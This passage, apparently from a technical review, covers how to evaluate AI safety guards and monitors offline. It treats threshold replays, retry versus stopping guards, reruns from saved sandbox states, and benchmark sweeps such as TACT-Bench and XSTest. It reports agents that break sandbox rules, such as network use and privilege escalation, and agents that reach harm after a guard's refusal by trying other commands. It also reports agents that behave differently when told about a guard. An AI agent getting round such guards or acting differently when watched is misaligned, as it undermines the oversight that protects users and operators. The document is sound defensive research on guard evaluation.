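Here $h$ is the dialogue up to and including the stop, and $b(h)$ is the probability of harm that the team assigns to a dialogue stopped there. Teams usually set $b(h)$ to 1 if harm had already occurred and 0 otherwise. The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\text{stop}\}$ is 1 for stopped dialogues and 0 for the rest, and $E_{\text{log}}$ averages over the log. A replay supplies the agree and stop terms, but the continue term requires other evidence.

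To apply the formula to the example log, we need to count dialogues. Suppose the log's 40 harmful turns fall in 20 of the 200 dialogues, two in each.

| Dialogues (of 200) | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| No block, no harm | 148 | 171 |
| No block, harm | 2 | 4 |
| First block after some harm | 2 | 3 |
| First block before any harm | 48 | 22 |

The bottom row includes dialogues in which the blocked turn is the first harmful one. A stopping guard would leave harm in 4 dialogues (2%) at a threshold of 0.5 and in 7 (3.5%) at 0.7, compared with 20 (10%) with no guard.

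With a retry guard, we don't know whether the dialogues in the bottom row would contain harm. Of the 48 at a threshold of 0.5, 16 went on to contain harm and 32 didn't, but those outcomes were logged without any blocking.

### What the formula assumes

One assumption is that only the threshold changes. The assistant, the guard model, the tools and the mix of users must stay the same, and so must anything else that affects the dialogue, even if it isn't logged. For example, the assumption fails if a supplier updates a model without changing its name.

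The replay's prediction also requires that users and assistants don't anticipate the change and behave as before until the guard acts. An agent that learns about the guard from its instructions may change its behavior from the first step. When Zhao and colleagues announced a gate this way, it stopped more episodes than the replay had predicted. In a chat service, users who hear about a stricter guard may word their opening message more carefully, which would make the stored dialogues a poor guide from turn 1.

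The team must also be able to reproduce the guard's decisions from the record. They can do this by applying a fixed threshold to the recorded scores, but not by recomputing scores that vary randomly. Suppose the live guard stopped dialogues at a threshold of 0.5, and it scored the same harmless message 0.4 half the time and 0.6 the other half. Every stored dialogue that continued past this message did so because the message happened to score 0.4. If the team scores the dialogues again, half of these messages get 0.6, and a replay at the old threshold stops dialogues that actually continued.

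Using the recorded scores removes the contradiction, but the replay then matches live behaviour only on average, because a live guard would draw a fresh score. If the guard's decision is random as well, the log must include the random number or the seed that produced it. Randomness can also be unintentional. Zhao and colleagues note that a model's output can depend on which other requests the server processes in the same batch.

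Finally, the team has to choose what value to give a stopped dialogue, and a log without stops can't confirm that choice. Counting the dialogue as harmless from then on is reasonable if the user leaves, but the user may open a new chat. At a threshold of 0.5, the guard stops 48 dialogues before any harm occurs. If a share $p$ of them led to a harmful answer in another chat, the harm rate would be $(4 + 48p)/200$. At $p = 1/3$ that is 10%, the same as with no guard. Zhao and colleagues ran this check on one of their own logs and found that their gate would exceed an illustrative 10% limit on harm once $p$ reached about 16%.

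### Why the log must record when harm occurred

The stop term depends on whether harm came before or after the stop. In the example log, a stopping guard at 0.5 ends 18 dialogues that contained harm. The harm came before the first block in 2 of them and at or after it in the other 16. If the log recorded only that harm occurred somewhere in the dialogue, the guard might have prevented the harm in all 18 or in none, so the harm rate could be anywhere from 1% to 10% instead of exactly 2%.

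Collecting more dialogues would estimate the two ends of this gap more precisely but wouldn't close it. Zhao and colleagues prove more generally that a log is sufficient for the agree and stop terms exactly when any two dialogues with identical records contribute equally to them. Two dialogues with the same scores and the same "harm occurred" flag fail this test if the harm came early in one and late in the other.

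### Permissive logs and strict logs

Because the guard blocked nothing in the example log, the team can replay any stopping threshold on it.

Suppose instead that a stopping guard had been live at 0.5 and had ended 50 of the logged dialogues early. A stricter threshold of 0.3 would still be easy to test. Any score that reaches 0.5 also reaches 0.3, so the stricter guard would have stopped each of the 50 at the same turn or earlier, and the log contains everything up to that turn.

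Only 25 of the 200 dialogues would ever have reached a looser threshold of 0.7, so at least 25 of the 50 that ended early would have continued to their natural end. The later turns of those dialogues never took place, so moving from a strict threshold to a looser one is a continue case, even when both guards are stopping guards.

Zhao and colleagues give an extreme example in which an operator replaces a gate that blocks every action with one that allows every action. An action does damage only if the data it relies on is out of date, and the log doesn't record whether it is. The old log looks the same whether the data is out of date 10% or 90% of the time. After the change, the damage rate is 10% in the first case and 90% in the second.

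They advise logging under the most permissive gate that is safe, then replaying stricter ones. A team can do this by shadow running, which means scoring live traffic with a guard and recording its decisions without enforcing them. This is hard to do safely because every harmful turn that makes the log informative reached a user, and few teams would accept that for the worst kinds of harm. The older, stricter guard then has to stay on for those harms, so the log can't be used to evaluate looser thresholds for them.

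Permissive logs contain no refusals by the guard, which is a drawback for retry guards. A log made under a retry guard records how users or agents respond to refusals, and that evidence can carry over to a different threshold under two conditions set out by Zhao and colleagues. Every situation that the new threshold leads to must have had some chance of occurring under the old one. The log must also record everything that the user or agent reacts to, everything the new guard reads, and everything needed to measure the harm.

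They haven't tested this approach. Hardly any two free-text histories are identical, so a team would have to group similar dialogues, and it couldn't confirm from the log alone that the grouping keeps the information needed to predict the new threshold's effect.

### Two services with the same curve

With retry guards, the ROC curve may also fail to determine the best attainable trade-off. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves that if a block has no effect on what comes next, the best ROC curve obtainable from the guard's information gives the best attainable trade-off exactly. But if blocks affect later turns, two services can have the same ROC curve and the same unblocked dialogues but different best attainable trade-offs.

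His proof uses dialogues of two requests and works with any probabilities. For example, suppose two services, A and B, each have 100 dialogues, 20 of which open with a harmful request. In both services, the guard gives every request the same score, and if it allows the opening request, the second is always harmless. The unblocked logs of the two services are therefore identical, apart from sampling noise.

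The services differ only in what users send after the guard blocks their opening request. These follow-up requests are all harmless in service A, but half of them are harmful in service B.

Suppose the team wants no harm. Since the scores carry no information, it has to block all 100 opening requests, and 80 of those blocks are false. In service A it can then allow everything that follows, so the total stays at 80 false blocks. In service B it must also block all 100 follow-ups, half of them harmless, which brings the total to 130 false blocks. A team in service B that relied on the unblocked log would expect the follow-ups to be safe to allow, but allowing them would lead to harm in 50 of the 100 dialogues.

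No amount of extra unblocked data would help, because the two services produce the same data. Ray concludes that no method that uses only static scores and unblocked records can find the best trade-off in every such service.

Ray also works through a model in which the guard's scores are informative, which is more realistic than a guard whose scores are all the same. Allowing the opening request ends the dialogue, and blocking it leads to one follow-up request. Of 100 opening requests, 40 score high (32 of them harmful) and 60 score low (12 of them harmful). The follow-up always scores low, but it is harmful 60% of the time when the blocked request scored high.

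In the model, harm occurs in 44 of 100 dialogues with no guard. For a guard that blocks high scores, a replay that treats each block as the end of the dialogue would predict harm in 12. But the guard also lets through 24 harmful follow-ups, so harm occurs in 36. The replay therefore predicts that the guard removes nearly three quarters of the harm, when it removes less than a fifth.

In the model, a guard that remembers what it has already blocked can keep harm at or below 5% with fewer false blocks than a fixed threshold can. The best such guard averages 0.55 false blocks per dialogue, compared with 1.14 for the best fixed threshold or random mixture of fixed thresholds.

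Ray derives a correction to the cost rule that covers this effect. If $p$ is the probability that the current turn is harmful, and $c_m$ and $c_f$ are again the costs of a miss and a false block, the guard should block when

$$c_m\,p - c_f\,(1-p) \ge \Gamma$$

where $\Gamma$ is how much higher the expected future cost is after a block than after a pass. With $\Gamma = 0$ this is the ordinary rule, whose cut-off is 0.09 if a miss is as bad as ten false blocks. Suppose a block also tends to provoke rewordings that cost as much, on average, as one extra false block. Then $\Gamma = 1$, and the cut-off doubles to 0.18. If a block instead tends to prevent later harm, $\Gamma$ is negative and the guard should block more readily. An unblocked log gives no estimate of $\Gamma$ for a retry guard, because half of the comparison is missing.

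The impossibility result applies only if the team can't rule out services like B. A team can still draw conclusions if it has good reason to think that refused users mostly give up, but that reason has to come from outside the log. The worry has some empirical support, since Ray's live reruns of an agent included attacks that succeeded only when a gate was present.

### Randomised logs and optimal stopping

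Off-policy evaluation uses records made under an old rule to estimate how a new one would perform. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, faced this problem on Yahoo's front page. The log recorded whether a visitor clicked the article Yahoo displayed, but not whether they would have clicked a different one.

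Their solution requires the site to choose articles at random while it collects the log. To test a new rule, the team keeps only the logged visits where the new rule would have chosen the article the visitor saw. If the site chose uniformly among $K$ articles, the team keeps each visit with probability $1/K$, whatever the visitor was like. The visits it keeps are therefore a fair sample of what would have happened under the new rule. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010) describes the same method.

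Replay needs about $KT$ logged visits to yield $T$ usable ones, so with $K = 20$ articles the team discards 95% of its log. Li and colleagues say that replay also works if the site chose articles at random with unequal probabilities, but that this wastes more data.

Another approach keeps the probabilities and uses them as weights. Suppose each dialogue contains one decision by the guard. If the old guard took action $a_i$ in dialogue $i$ with known probability $p_i$, the estimate is

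$$\hat{P}_{\text{new}}(\text{harm}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\mathbf{1}\{a_i = a_i^{\text{new}}\}}{p_i}\; y_i$$

where $a_i^{\text{new}}$ is the action the new setting would take and $y_i$ is 1 if harm followed and 0 otherwise. A dialogue in which the guard blocked on a one-in-ten chance counts ten times, standing in for the nine similar ones in which it didn't block.

Ordinary guard logs don't allow this reweighting, because a threshold is a fixed rule. Under a threshold of 0.7, every turn that scores 0.62 passes, so the log contains no dialogues in which the guard blocked at that score and which could be given extra weight. A fixed rule treats users alike, and it spares the team from explaining why the guard deliberately passed a turn that it scored as harmful.

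Replaying a stopping guard doesn't require randomised logs. Optimal stopping is the study of when to end a process, such as waiting for better offers on a house. *Sample Efficient Policy Search for Optimal Stopping Domains* (2017), by Goel, Dann and Brunskill, observes that a single full-length record provides a sample result for every stopping rule under consideration. With the complete list of offers on a house, for example, you can work out what any rule for accepting one would have earned. Similarly, 200 full-length dialogues give 200 samples for each threshold a team wants to try.

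This works only if the logged dialogues run to full length, but a strict guard cuts dialogues short. It also requires a known payoff for stopping. A house seller knows the price of each offer, but a team that stops a dialogue has to assign a value to stopping.

### Worst-case bounds

When a retry guard leaves some dialogues open, the team can still calculate the best and worst results compatible with the log. They count every open dialogue as harmless for the lower bound and harmful for the upper bound. Zhao and colleagues take this approach from Charles Manski, who developed it for incomplete data in economics.

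| Retry guard | Settled harmful | Open | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.5 | 4 | 48 | 2.0% | 26.0% |
| Threshold 0.7 | 7 | 22 | 3.5% | 14.5% |

The harm rate with no guard, 10%, lies inside both ranges, so we can't tell from the log whether either retry guard reduces harm, or which is better. The lower bound would be correct if every refused user gave up, and the upper bound if every refused user eventually got a harmful answer. False blocks are also uncertain, because a user who rewords a harmless question may set off the guard again.

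Stricter thresholds and longer dialogues both widen the range, because the guard then blocks something in more of the dialogues. In the example log, dialogues average five turns, and a threshold of 0.5 blocks something in 25% of them. At the same rate per turn, it would block something in about 68% of 20-turn dialogues, and we couldn't determine from the log how most of those would have ended. A stopping guard doesn't have this problem, however long the dialogues are.

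A wide range can still be enough for a decision. If the team can accept harm in 15% of dialogues, the log alone is enough to accept the retry guard at 0.7, before allowing for sampling error, but not to decide on the one at 0.5. In one of the logs Zhao and colleagues collected, the range for a retry gate was 10% to 45%, which included their 25% limit and so left the decision open.

The range narrows if the team assumes that a refusal never turns a harmless dialogue into a harmful one. Only 16 of the 48 open dialogues at 0.5 later contained harm in the log, so the upper bound falls from 26% to 10%. The assumption seems plausible for most people with ordinary questions, but it rules out in advance the possibility that the guard does more harm than good, and it is false in Ray's service B.

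### Reruns from saved states

The team can find out how the open dialogues end by restoring the situation at the first block, issuing the refusal, and letting the exchange continue. In the example, this means running 48 continuations instead of 200 complete dialogues. If 6 of them ended in harm, the harm rate for the retry guard at 0.5 would be (4 + 6)/200, or 5%. The team could also run a random sample of the 48, with a larger margin of error.

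The team has to save states while it makes the log, but only at the running maxima, where a threshold guard can first block. In the mouldy-bathroom dialogue, with scores of 0.10, 0.62, 0.35 and 0.91, a team interested in thresholds above 0.3 would save the states at turns 2 and 4.

The main weakness is that a restored run may differ from a live one. A tool may return newer data, or a background process may be missing. Zhao and colleagues checked only that the files matched. They also prove that if restoring changes the probability of any outcome by at most $\gamma$, the estimated overall harm rate is wrong by at most $\gamma$ times the share of open dialogues. With $\gamma$ at 10 percentage points and 48 of 200 dialogues open, that is 2.4 points. If the true rate is 5% and the team wants to show that it is below 7%, no number of reruns can reliably do so, because the possible error is larger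 than the 2-point gap.

Reruns work best when a machine responds to the block. An agent can choose a different command, or an assistant can write a new reply after the guard blocks its first one. When a person responds, there is no saved state to restore.

### Simulated users

A language model can play the refused user instead. This is inexpensive, exposes nobody to harm, and works for any threshold. Zhao and colleagues simulated the customer from the start in their airline test, so the reruns could include the customer's side of the conversation.

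Li and colleagues avoided simulators for news recommendation because a good one is hard to build and, as an approximation, still introduces a bias of unknown size. The problem is worse for a guard, because the simulator has to predict how people react when the guard refuses, and the team can't check those predictions against a log that contains no such refusals.

The log may contain the assistant's own refusals, which would give some evidence of how users react to being blocked. But the assistant probably refuses different requests from those the guard would block, and the people who make them may react differently. A simulated user who gives up too easily would make every retry guard look good. It seems safer to use simulators to discover ways a guard might fail than to estimate how often it does.

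### Randomised blocking near the threshold

A team can also add the missing randomness by assigning thresholds at random. Suppose the live retry guard uses 0.7 and the team is considering 0.5. The team randomly assigns one of the two thresholds to each new dialogue and keeps it until the dialogue ends. The choice makes no difference to dialogues in which no turn scores between 0.5 and 0.7. In the others, some users are blocked and similar users aren't, so comparing the two groups shows how blocking affects real people.

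Drawing once per dialogue keeps the team from having to discard most of its data. If the guard made a separate 50:50 choice at each borderline turn, a dialogue with five such turns would match any particular fixed threshold only 1 time in 32.

Harmful borderline turns are scarce, however. In the example log, 34 of 1,000 turns score between 0.5 and 0.7, and 6 of those are harmful. Half the dialogues would use the lower threshold, so the guard would block about 3 harmful borderline turns per 1,000, along with about 14 legitimate ones. Observing what happens after 100 harmful borderline turns are blocked would take about 33,000 turns. If 1 turn in 1,000 were harmful instead of 40, it would take about 1.3 million turns.

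The experiment also affects real users, which replay was meant to avoid. If the live guard already uses 0.5, testing 0.7 means deliberately letting through harmful turns that the current setting would have blocked. Users who notice that the guard is inconsistent may resend a blocked message in a new chat, which mixes the two groups. The results apply only to the band of scores that the team randomised, so a trial between 0.5 and 0.7 provides little evidence about a threshold of 0.3.

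## Experiments that compare replay with live runs

The most direct test of a replay is to switch the new guard on and compare the actual harm rate with the one the replay predicted. Zhao and colleagues did this with AI agents, in 16 runs totaling about 49,000 episodes. An episode is one attempt at a task and corresponds to a dialogue in chat.

### The two test environments

In the first environment, an agent works on coding tasks by typing commands in a sandbox, an isolated computer where it can't damage anything real. A second, smaller model scores each command before it runs. A program counts an episode as harmful if the agent breaks any of four rules, which forbid using the network, changing files outside its own folders, running destructive commands outside those folders, and giving itself extra privileges. In the second environment, the agent handles bookings for an airline while a language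 model plays the customer. An episode there is harmful if the agent changes a booking in a way that breaks the airline's written policy.

Every log came from a guard that blocked nothing. For eight of the nine registered runs, Zhao and colleagues fixed the sample, the analysis and a margin before launch. The margin was the largest gap between the prediction and the live result that they would accept as a match. They declared a match only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lay inside the margin. This test is harder to pass than finding "no significant difference", which can happen in a small experiment just because the data are too noisy to detect one.

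### Stopping guards

The replay of a stopping guard matched live runs in all three settings, with a margin of 3 percentage points.

| Setting | Harm with no guard | Replay's prediction | Live result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox, 14-billion-parameter agent | 9.4% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Sandbox, 27-billion-parameter agent | about 33% | about 23% | about 22.5% |
| Airline | 51.2% | 46.3% | 46.2% |

A margin of three percentage points is loose for the airline, as Zhao and colleagues say. The guard prevented harm in only about 5% of episodes there, so an error that large would be more than half of its effect. The actual error was much smaller. Replay predicted 555 harmful episodes out of 1,200, and the live runs had 554.

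Much of this agreement follows from the design of the experiment. The agent didn't know about the guard, so it had no reason to behave differently before a stop, and both the replay and the live count assume that no harm follows one. The live runs therefore check that the software and the models behave as the theory requires, but they can't test whether harm follows a stop.

The smaller agent's log also gives an idea of how often a stopping guard interrupts harmless work. The guard would have stopped 372 of 1,000 episodes before any harm occurred, and only 55 of those later contained harm in the log. About six in seven of these stops would therefore have ended a harmless episode. The amount of useful work they would have prevented is hard to estimate, because the agent failed about 87% of its tasks in a similar log even without a guard.

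Without knowing when harm occurred, Zhao and colleagues could certify only a higher limit in every sandbox log. The limit rose from 6.4% to 15.9% on 300 episodes, from 5.1% to 11.1% on the 1,000-episode log, and from 25.3% to 35.3% for the larger agent. For the airline log, they recovered the timing in all 1,200 episodes by rerunning the checker on the stored commands. This worked because the state of the booking database depends only on the agent's commands. A chat service can also recover the timing if it has stored the text of every turn and can label it reliably.

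Longer episodes made retry guards harder to replay, but not stopping guards. In a log of 600 episodes with up to 40 steps each, the predicted harm rate for a stopping guard stayed at 4.3% from step 15 onwards, or 6.7% if every episode with an unknown outcome is counted as harmful. For a retry guard, the range of possible harm rates widened from 1.8–3.0% after one step to 4.3–47.3% after 40.

### Retry guards

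The largest experiment used one log of 7,200 sandbox episodes to predict the effect of two guards that each allowed the agent two retries. The looser guard would have blocked something in 14% of the episodes and the stricter one in 41%. While making the log, Zhao and colleagues saved the state of the sandbox before every command that scored above a low cut-off. They reran each guard's blocked episodes from these saved states. They recorded the predictions before looking at the live results, and set a margin of 1.5 points.

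| Method | Harm, looser guard | Harm, stricter guard |
|---|---|---|
| Log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Log plus reruns of blocked episodes | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Live guard | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Treating each refusal as a stop | 24.5% | 10.0% |
| Ignoring the guard | 34.5% | 34.5% |
| Deleting the blocked commands from the log | 31.1% | 19.0% |

The reruns matched the live results for both guards, and none of the three shortcuts in the bottom rows did.

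The range for the stricter guard comes from the 2,837 episodes, out of 7,200, whose outcome depended on what the agent did after a refusal. In 4,271 of the others, the guard would have blocked nothing, and 387 of these contained harm. In the remaining 92, the first block came at the last permitted step, so nothing could follow it, and 23 of these already contained harm. If all 2,837 had ended in harm, the rate would have been (387 + 23 + 2,837)/7,200, or 45.1%. In the reruns, 730 of them did, which gives 15.8%.

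About 310 of those 730 episodes already contained harm before the block. In the other 420 or so, the agent first did harm after a refusal, and a replay that treats a refusal as a stop misses these episodes. Refusals still prevented a lot of harm. Of the 2,929 episodes that the guard would have blocked, about 2,090 contained harm in the original log, compared with 753 after the reruns.

Treating refusals as stops could also lead to the wrong decision. Zhao and colleagues had declared in advance that they would approve a guard if harm was at most 25% and the agent completed at least 37% of its tasks, with 95% confidence in each bound. The stricter guard passed and the looser one failed, both in the live runs and when using the log with reruns, but the log alone wasn't enough to decide either case.

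If refusals counted as stops, the team would wrongly approve the looser guard, with 24.5% harm, and wrongly reject the stricter one, because each stop also counts as a failed task. If the team also allowed for sampling error, the upper bound on the looser guard's harm would exceed 25% and neither guard would pass.

Two smaller experiments gave similar results. For a retry guard on the smaller sandbox agent, the log alone gave a range of 2.3% to 42.2%. Reruns of 485 blocked episodes narrowed the range to an estimate of 2.9%, and the live rate was 3.0%. In the airline environment, reruns predicted 49.8%, the same as the live rate.

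Live harm was 0.1 to 0.8 points higher than predicted in all four comparisons. For both guards in the large experiment, the 90% interval for the gap excludes zero, so noise probably doesn't explain all of it. The cause could be something the restored files didn't capture, but the experiment can't confirm this. A team with a replay result just under its limit should allow for an error of about this size.

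Reruns also have to start from the same state as the live run. In a separate test, one agent began a task and a second agent took over its files. The second agent caused harm in 11.5% of live handovers. It caused harm in about 11.8% of tests that started from a saved copy of the first agent's files, and in 17.8% of tests that started from a clean set of files.

The number of agent calls saved by replay depends on whether the team already has a log. The reruns used 15% of the calls needed to run both guards live on all 7,200 tasks. A smaller live test, just large enough to reach both correct decisions in about 90% of random samples, would have needed twice as many calls as the reruns. But if the team has to create the log first, that live test needs less than half as many calls as the log and reruns together.

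### Changes that broke the prediction

Zhao and colleagues ran 400 tasks twice with a stopping guard, telling the agent about the guard in its instructions only in one run. The unannounced guard stopped 153 episodes, close to the replay's prediction. The announced guard stopped 181, about 7 percentage points more than predicted. Harm occurred in 10 of the 400 episodes in each run.

Surprisingly, the agent triggered the guard more often when it was told about the guard. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of being told about it from the effect of different wording in the instructions. The distinction hardly matters for a replay, since either effect changes the agent's behaviour before the first block.

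A replay is even more sensitive to a change of model. When Zhao and colleagues gave a new model the inputs from 99 logged episodes, it reproduced none of the episodes from start to finish. The original model reproduced all 99 with the same numerical software, but only 2 with a different version of the low-level code that does the arithmetic. A team that changes the threshold and the assistant in the same release therefore can't predict the combined effect by replaying the old log.

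All these experiments used models from one family, and none of the agents was trying to get around the guard. The harm rates wouldn't carry over to a chat service. The size of the error from treating refusals as stops, relative to the other errors, seems likely to carry over, because that error comes from what happens after the block.

### What a false block costs

Zhao and colleagues mostly measured harm. The best evidence on the effect on legitimate users comes from *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which simulates customer service at an online shop. A language model plays the customer, and the assistant can look up orders, issue refunds and change account details. Some simulated customers want something the shop's policy forbids. The results below come only from the 1,242 benign episodes, in which the customer asks for something the policy allows. Six models played the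 assistant, with 207 episodes each.

One of the guards, Policy-Guard, is a language model that reads the conversation and the policy before the assistant changes anything in the database. If it blocks a change, it explains what is missing and lets the assistant try again, so it is a retry guard. It returns a verdict without a score, so it has no threshold to vary, but its blocks still show what can happen after a refusal.

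Policy-Guard blocked something in 307 of the 1,242 benign episodes, or 24.7%. This figure is a poor measure of the cost to customers, because the 374 blocked actions had very different consequences:

- 52 were not authorised for the task, so the guard was right to block them.
- 175 were authorised and passed later in the same episode, once the assistant had completed a missing step such as asking the customer to confirm.
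- 147 were authorised and never passed. They fell in 101 episodes, and 100 of those failed.

In one failed episode, the shop had already approved a refund, and the customer's profile showed the approval. The assistant checked the customer's identity, found the approval, read out the details and got a clear yes. Policy-Guard blocked the refund three times because it required separate proof that someone had reviewed the claim, although the approval on the profile was how the shop recorded a completed review. The assistant eventually handed the customer to a human.

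A replay would give 322 false blocks if it counted blocked authorised actions, or 307 customers cut off if it treated each block as the end of the dialogue. But failed benign episodes rose by 83, from 91 without a guard to 174 with Policy-Guard. For a retry guard, this increase is much closer to what a customer would care about, although it leaves out the annoyance of delays.

Comparing two guards by their number of blocks can be just as misleading. Hashemi Rad and colleagues tested Policy-Guard with and without its checklist of requirements, using Claude Opus 4.8 as the assistant. The guard interrupted 32 of 207 benign episodes with the checklist and only 10 without it. Yet the average success rate on benign tasks was only about two points lower with the checklist (84.8% versus 86.9%). The assistant recovered in many of the 32 interrupted episodes but failed in all 10 of those interrupted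 without the checklist. This may be because a specific objection is easier for the assistant to address.

The second guard in the benchmark, Tool-Guard, applies fixed rules to the proposed action and the database. It blocked actions in 32 of the 1,242 benign episodes, and every blocked action was unauthorised. A team that labelled whole episodes as benign and counted every block in them as false would wrongly record errors in those 32 episodes.

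### What people do after a block

In all of these experiments, a model responds to the block, and a person may react differently. No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned chat users to different guard thresholds and recorded what they did after a block.

Companies have the means to run such an experiment. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes live tests in which Meta compares groups of users for every update to its chatbot models and tracks false refusals, among other measures. *SAGE* (2026) reports live tests of different prompts for a mental-health chatbot. A prompt that increased safety violations could not be adopted, however many users it retained. Both sets of tests vary the assistant and use safety as a check, so neither shows the effect of a stricter guard.

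The closest published test comes from the chatbot company Chai. In *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight*, Lu, Korshuk and colleagues (2023) assigned new users to different chatbots and counted how many returned after 30 days. They ran one chatbot with and without a moderation layer that rejected unsafe messages. With the layer, its retention was 34.5% higher than a baseline chatbot's, and without the layer it was 27.6% higher, so the moderated version kept about 5% more users than the unmoderated one.

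This is weak evidence that moderation needn't drive people away. The paper gives no group sizes or confidence intervals and tests only one setting of the moderation layer. Lu and colleagues also say a "safety threshold" between 62.2% and 70.2% is best for retention, but those numbers are average safety scores for the replies of two differently trained chatbots, so they don't help in choosing a guard's threshold.

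The wording of a refusal may affect what users do next. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, showed 480 people prewritten replies to requests and collected 3,840 ratings. Replies that gave general information without usable details reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The motive assigned to participants, harmless or harmful, made almost no difference. The study measured only how people said they felt. But if frustration affects behaviour, the outcome of a retry guard depends on its refusal message as well as its threshold, and a test with one message may not predict the result with another.

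Chat logs suggest that many people try again when an answer disappoints them. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) classifies 31% of all user messages in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, as repeat attempts at an earlier request. Most of these include feedback on what was wrong. The figure covers every kind of unsatisfactory answer, so it isn't the retry rate after a refusal, but it makes it risky to assume that refused users will give up.

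*Useless but Safe?* (2026) simulates harmless users who respond to a refusal by rewording the question, explaining their purpose or moving to a related topic. The simulation can show whether an assistant recovers when users do these things, but not how often real users do them, because the researchers wrote the rules for what a simulated user may try next.

The best evidence on how people respond to an automated block comes from Facebook comments. In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) studied 412 million comments that a classifier had scored for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments that scored above one threshold and deleted those above a higher one, with a warning to the commenter. The study used regression discontinuity, which relies on comments just above a threshold being much like those just below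 it. A sudden change in later behaviour at the threshold is therefore probably an effect of the intervention.

Users whose comments Facebook deleted broke the rules less often afterwards. They also posted less at first, but their activity gradually recovered and they continued to break the rules less often. In threads with 20 or fewer earlier comments, deletion also reduced rule-breaking by other people. Hiding a comment had little effect, perhaps because the author received no warning. Public comment threads differ from private chats, though, because someone who posts a threat has an audience and an account to lose, while someone who wants instructions from a chatbot has a reason to keep trying.

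The method could work for chat. A team with a live retry guard at 0.7 could compare what happens after turns that score just below 0.7 and just above it. Because this needs only the threshold already in force, it avoids the ethical objection that Horta Ribeiro and colleagues raise to randomised trials of moderation.

The comparison would need a large log. If scores are spread evenly within each band of the example log, only about 14 of its 1,000 turns fall within 0.05 of a threshold of 0.7. Like a randomised trial, the comparison would also provide little evidence about scores far from the threshold.

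## Threshold sweeps on stored prompts and dialogues

A threshold sweep applies many thresholds to the same stored scores. Most published sweeps use single benchmark prompts, so they leave out what would have happened after a block. But they show how much a trade-off curve depends on which legitimate and harmful turns are included, and on what the assistant would have done without the guard.

### The default of 0.5

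In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B did best at a threshold of about 0.1. Their F1 fell as the threshold rose further, so a fair number of harmful items must have scored between 0.1 and 0.5. The sweep also included Gemma 3 27B, a general-purpose model prompted to act as a guard. Its results barely changed with the threshold, and it flagged too much at every threshold tested.

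Gemma still ranked prompts well. On general English prompts, its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.893, compared with 0.860 for ShieldGemma 9B. Because it also flagged too many prompts, the thresholds that would have helped were probably very close to 1, where an evenly spaced grid has few points.

The 0.1 threshold depends partly on how much of the data is harmful. In two of the benchmark's three parts, about half the items are harmful, and F1 tends to peak at a lower threshold when harm is common. In the example log, F1 is highest at 0.7. If half the turns were harmful and the guard kept the same recall and false-block rate at each threshold, F1 would be 0.93 at a threshold of 0.3, 0.90 at 0.5 and 0.82 at 0.7. The 0.1 threshold is therefore a poor guide for a team with little harm in its traffic.

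The benchmark also has a "sensitive" category for items on which its annotators had no clear majority. The guards often scored these items as clearly safe or clearly harmful, so a team that sent only items with middling scores to human reviewers would miss many of them.

For other guards, a threshold of 0.5 is too low. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for a judgment that the developer specifies. For each of 970 prompts, they stored one answer from a small assistant, Qwen2.5-1.5B, along with Jev's score for the prompt and, unless the answer was a refusal, its score for the answer. They then replayed several guard designs on these records.

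With a threshold of 0.5 on prompts, the system answered 2.4% of harmful prompts and refused 10.8% of harmless ones. A two-stage design blocked prompts that scored 0.9 or more, passed those below 0.3, and checked the assistant's answers to the rest. It refused only 4.0% of harmless prompts but answered 5.6% of harmful ones.

When Cognetti and Krishnamachari raised the single guard's threshold to 0.765, it refused 4.0% of harmless prompts, the same share as the two-stage design, and only 4.6% of harmful prompts got an answer. This made it better than the untuned two-stage design, although it had looked worse on harmless refusals at its default threshold. Tuning all three thresholds of the two-stage design then lowered its share of harmful prompts answered to 3.9%. These differences are small, and the researchers measured them on the same prompts that they used to choose the thresholds.

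### Which legitimate turns are in the sample

A guard's false-block rate depends on which legitimate turns it is measured on, so a guard can do well on one collection and badly on another. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set each guard's threshold so that it blocked 1% of 10,000 opening messages from WildChat. He had removed conversations flagged as toxic, which probably also removed some harmless messages on sensitive subjects.

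He then tested the guards on XSTest, a benchmark whose prompts include 250 harmless ones that look risky, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. One of the guards was a version of Qwen3Guard that he had fine-tuned on harmful and harmless requests, each in three wordings. At the threshold that blocked 1% of WildChat messages, it blocked 9.4% of the XSTest prompts.

The next table compares it with the original Qwen3Guard. Recall here is the share of 105 indirectly worded harmful requests, none of which were in the training data, that each guard blocked.

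| False blocks on WildChat | Original: recall | Original: false blocks on XSTest | Fine-tuned: recall | Fine-tuned: false blocks on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 0.0% | 47% | 0.3% |
| 0.5% | 8% | 0.0% | 81% | 5.8% |
| 1% | 24% | 0.4% | 89% | 9.4% |
| 2% | 45% | 1.6% | 95% | 16.3% |
| 5% | 62% | 8.0% | 96% | 32.7% |
| 10% | 68% | 11.2% | 98% | 46.1% |

When false blocks are measured on WildChat and held at 1%, fine-tuning raises recall from 24% to 89%. The improvement is less than half as large when false blocks are measured on XSTest. The original guard catches 62% of the harmful requests when it blocks 8.0% of the XSTest prompts, and the fine-tuned guard catches 89% when it blocks 9.4%. The fine-tuned guard is still better, but a team whose users often wrote prompts like those in XSTest would have to accept many more false blocks to get the extra recall.

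How much more the guard blocks depends on the mix of prompts. If a quarter of a service's legitimate prompts resembled XSTest and the rest resembled WildChat, the fine-tuned guard would block 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 9.4%, or about 3.1%, of legitimate prompts at the threshold that blocks 1% of WildChat prompts. A service for programmers or crime writers might have a mix like that.

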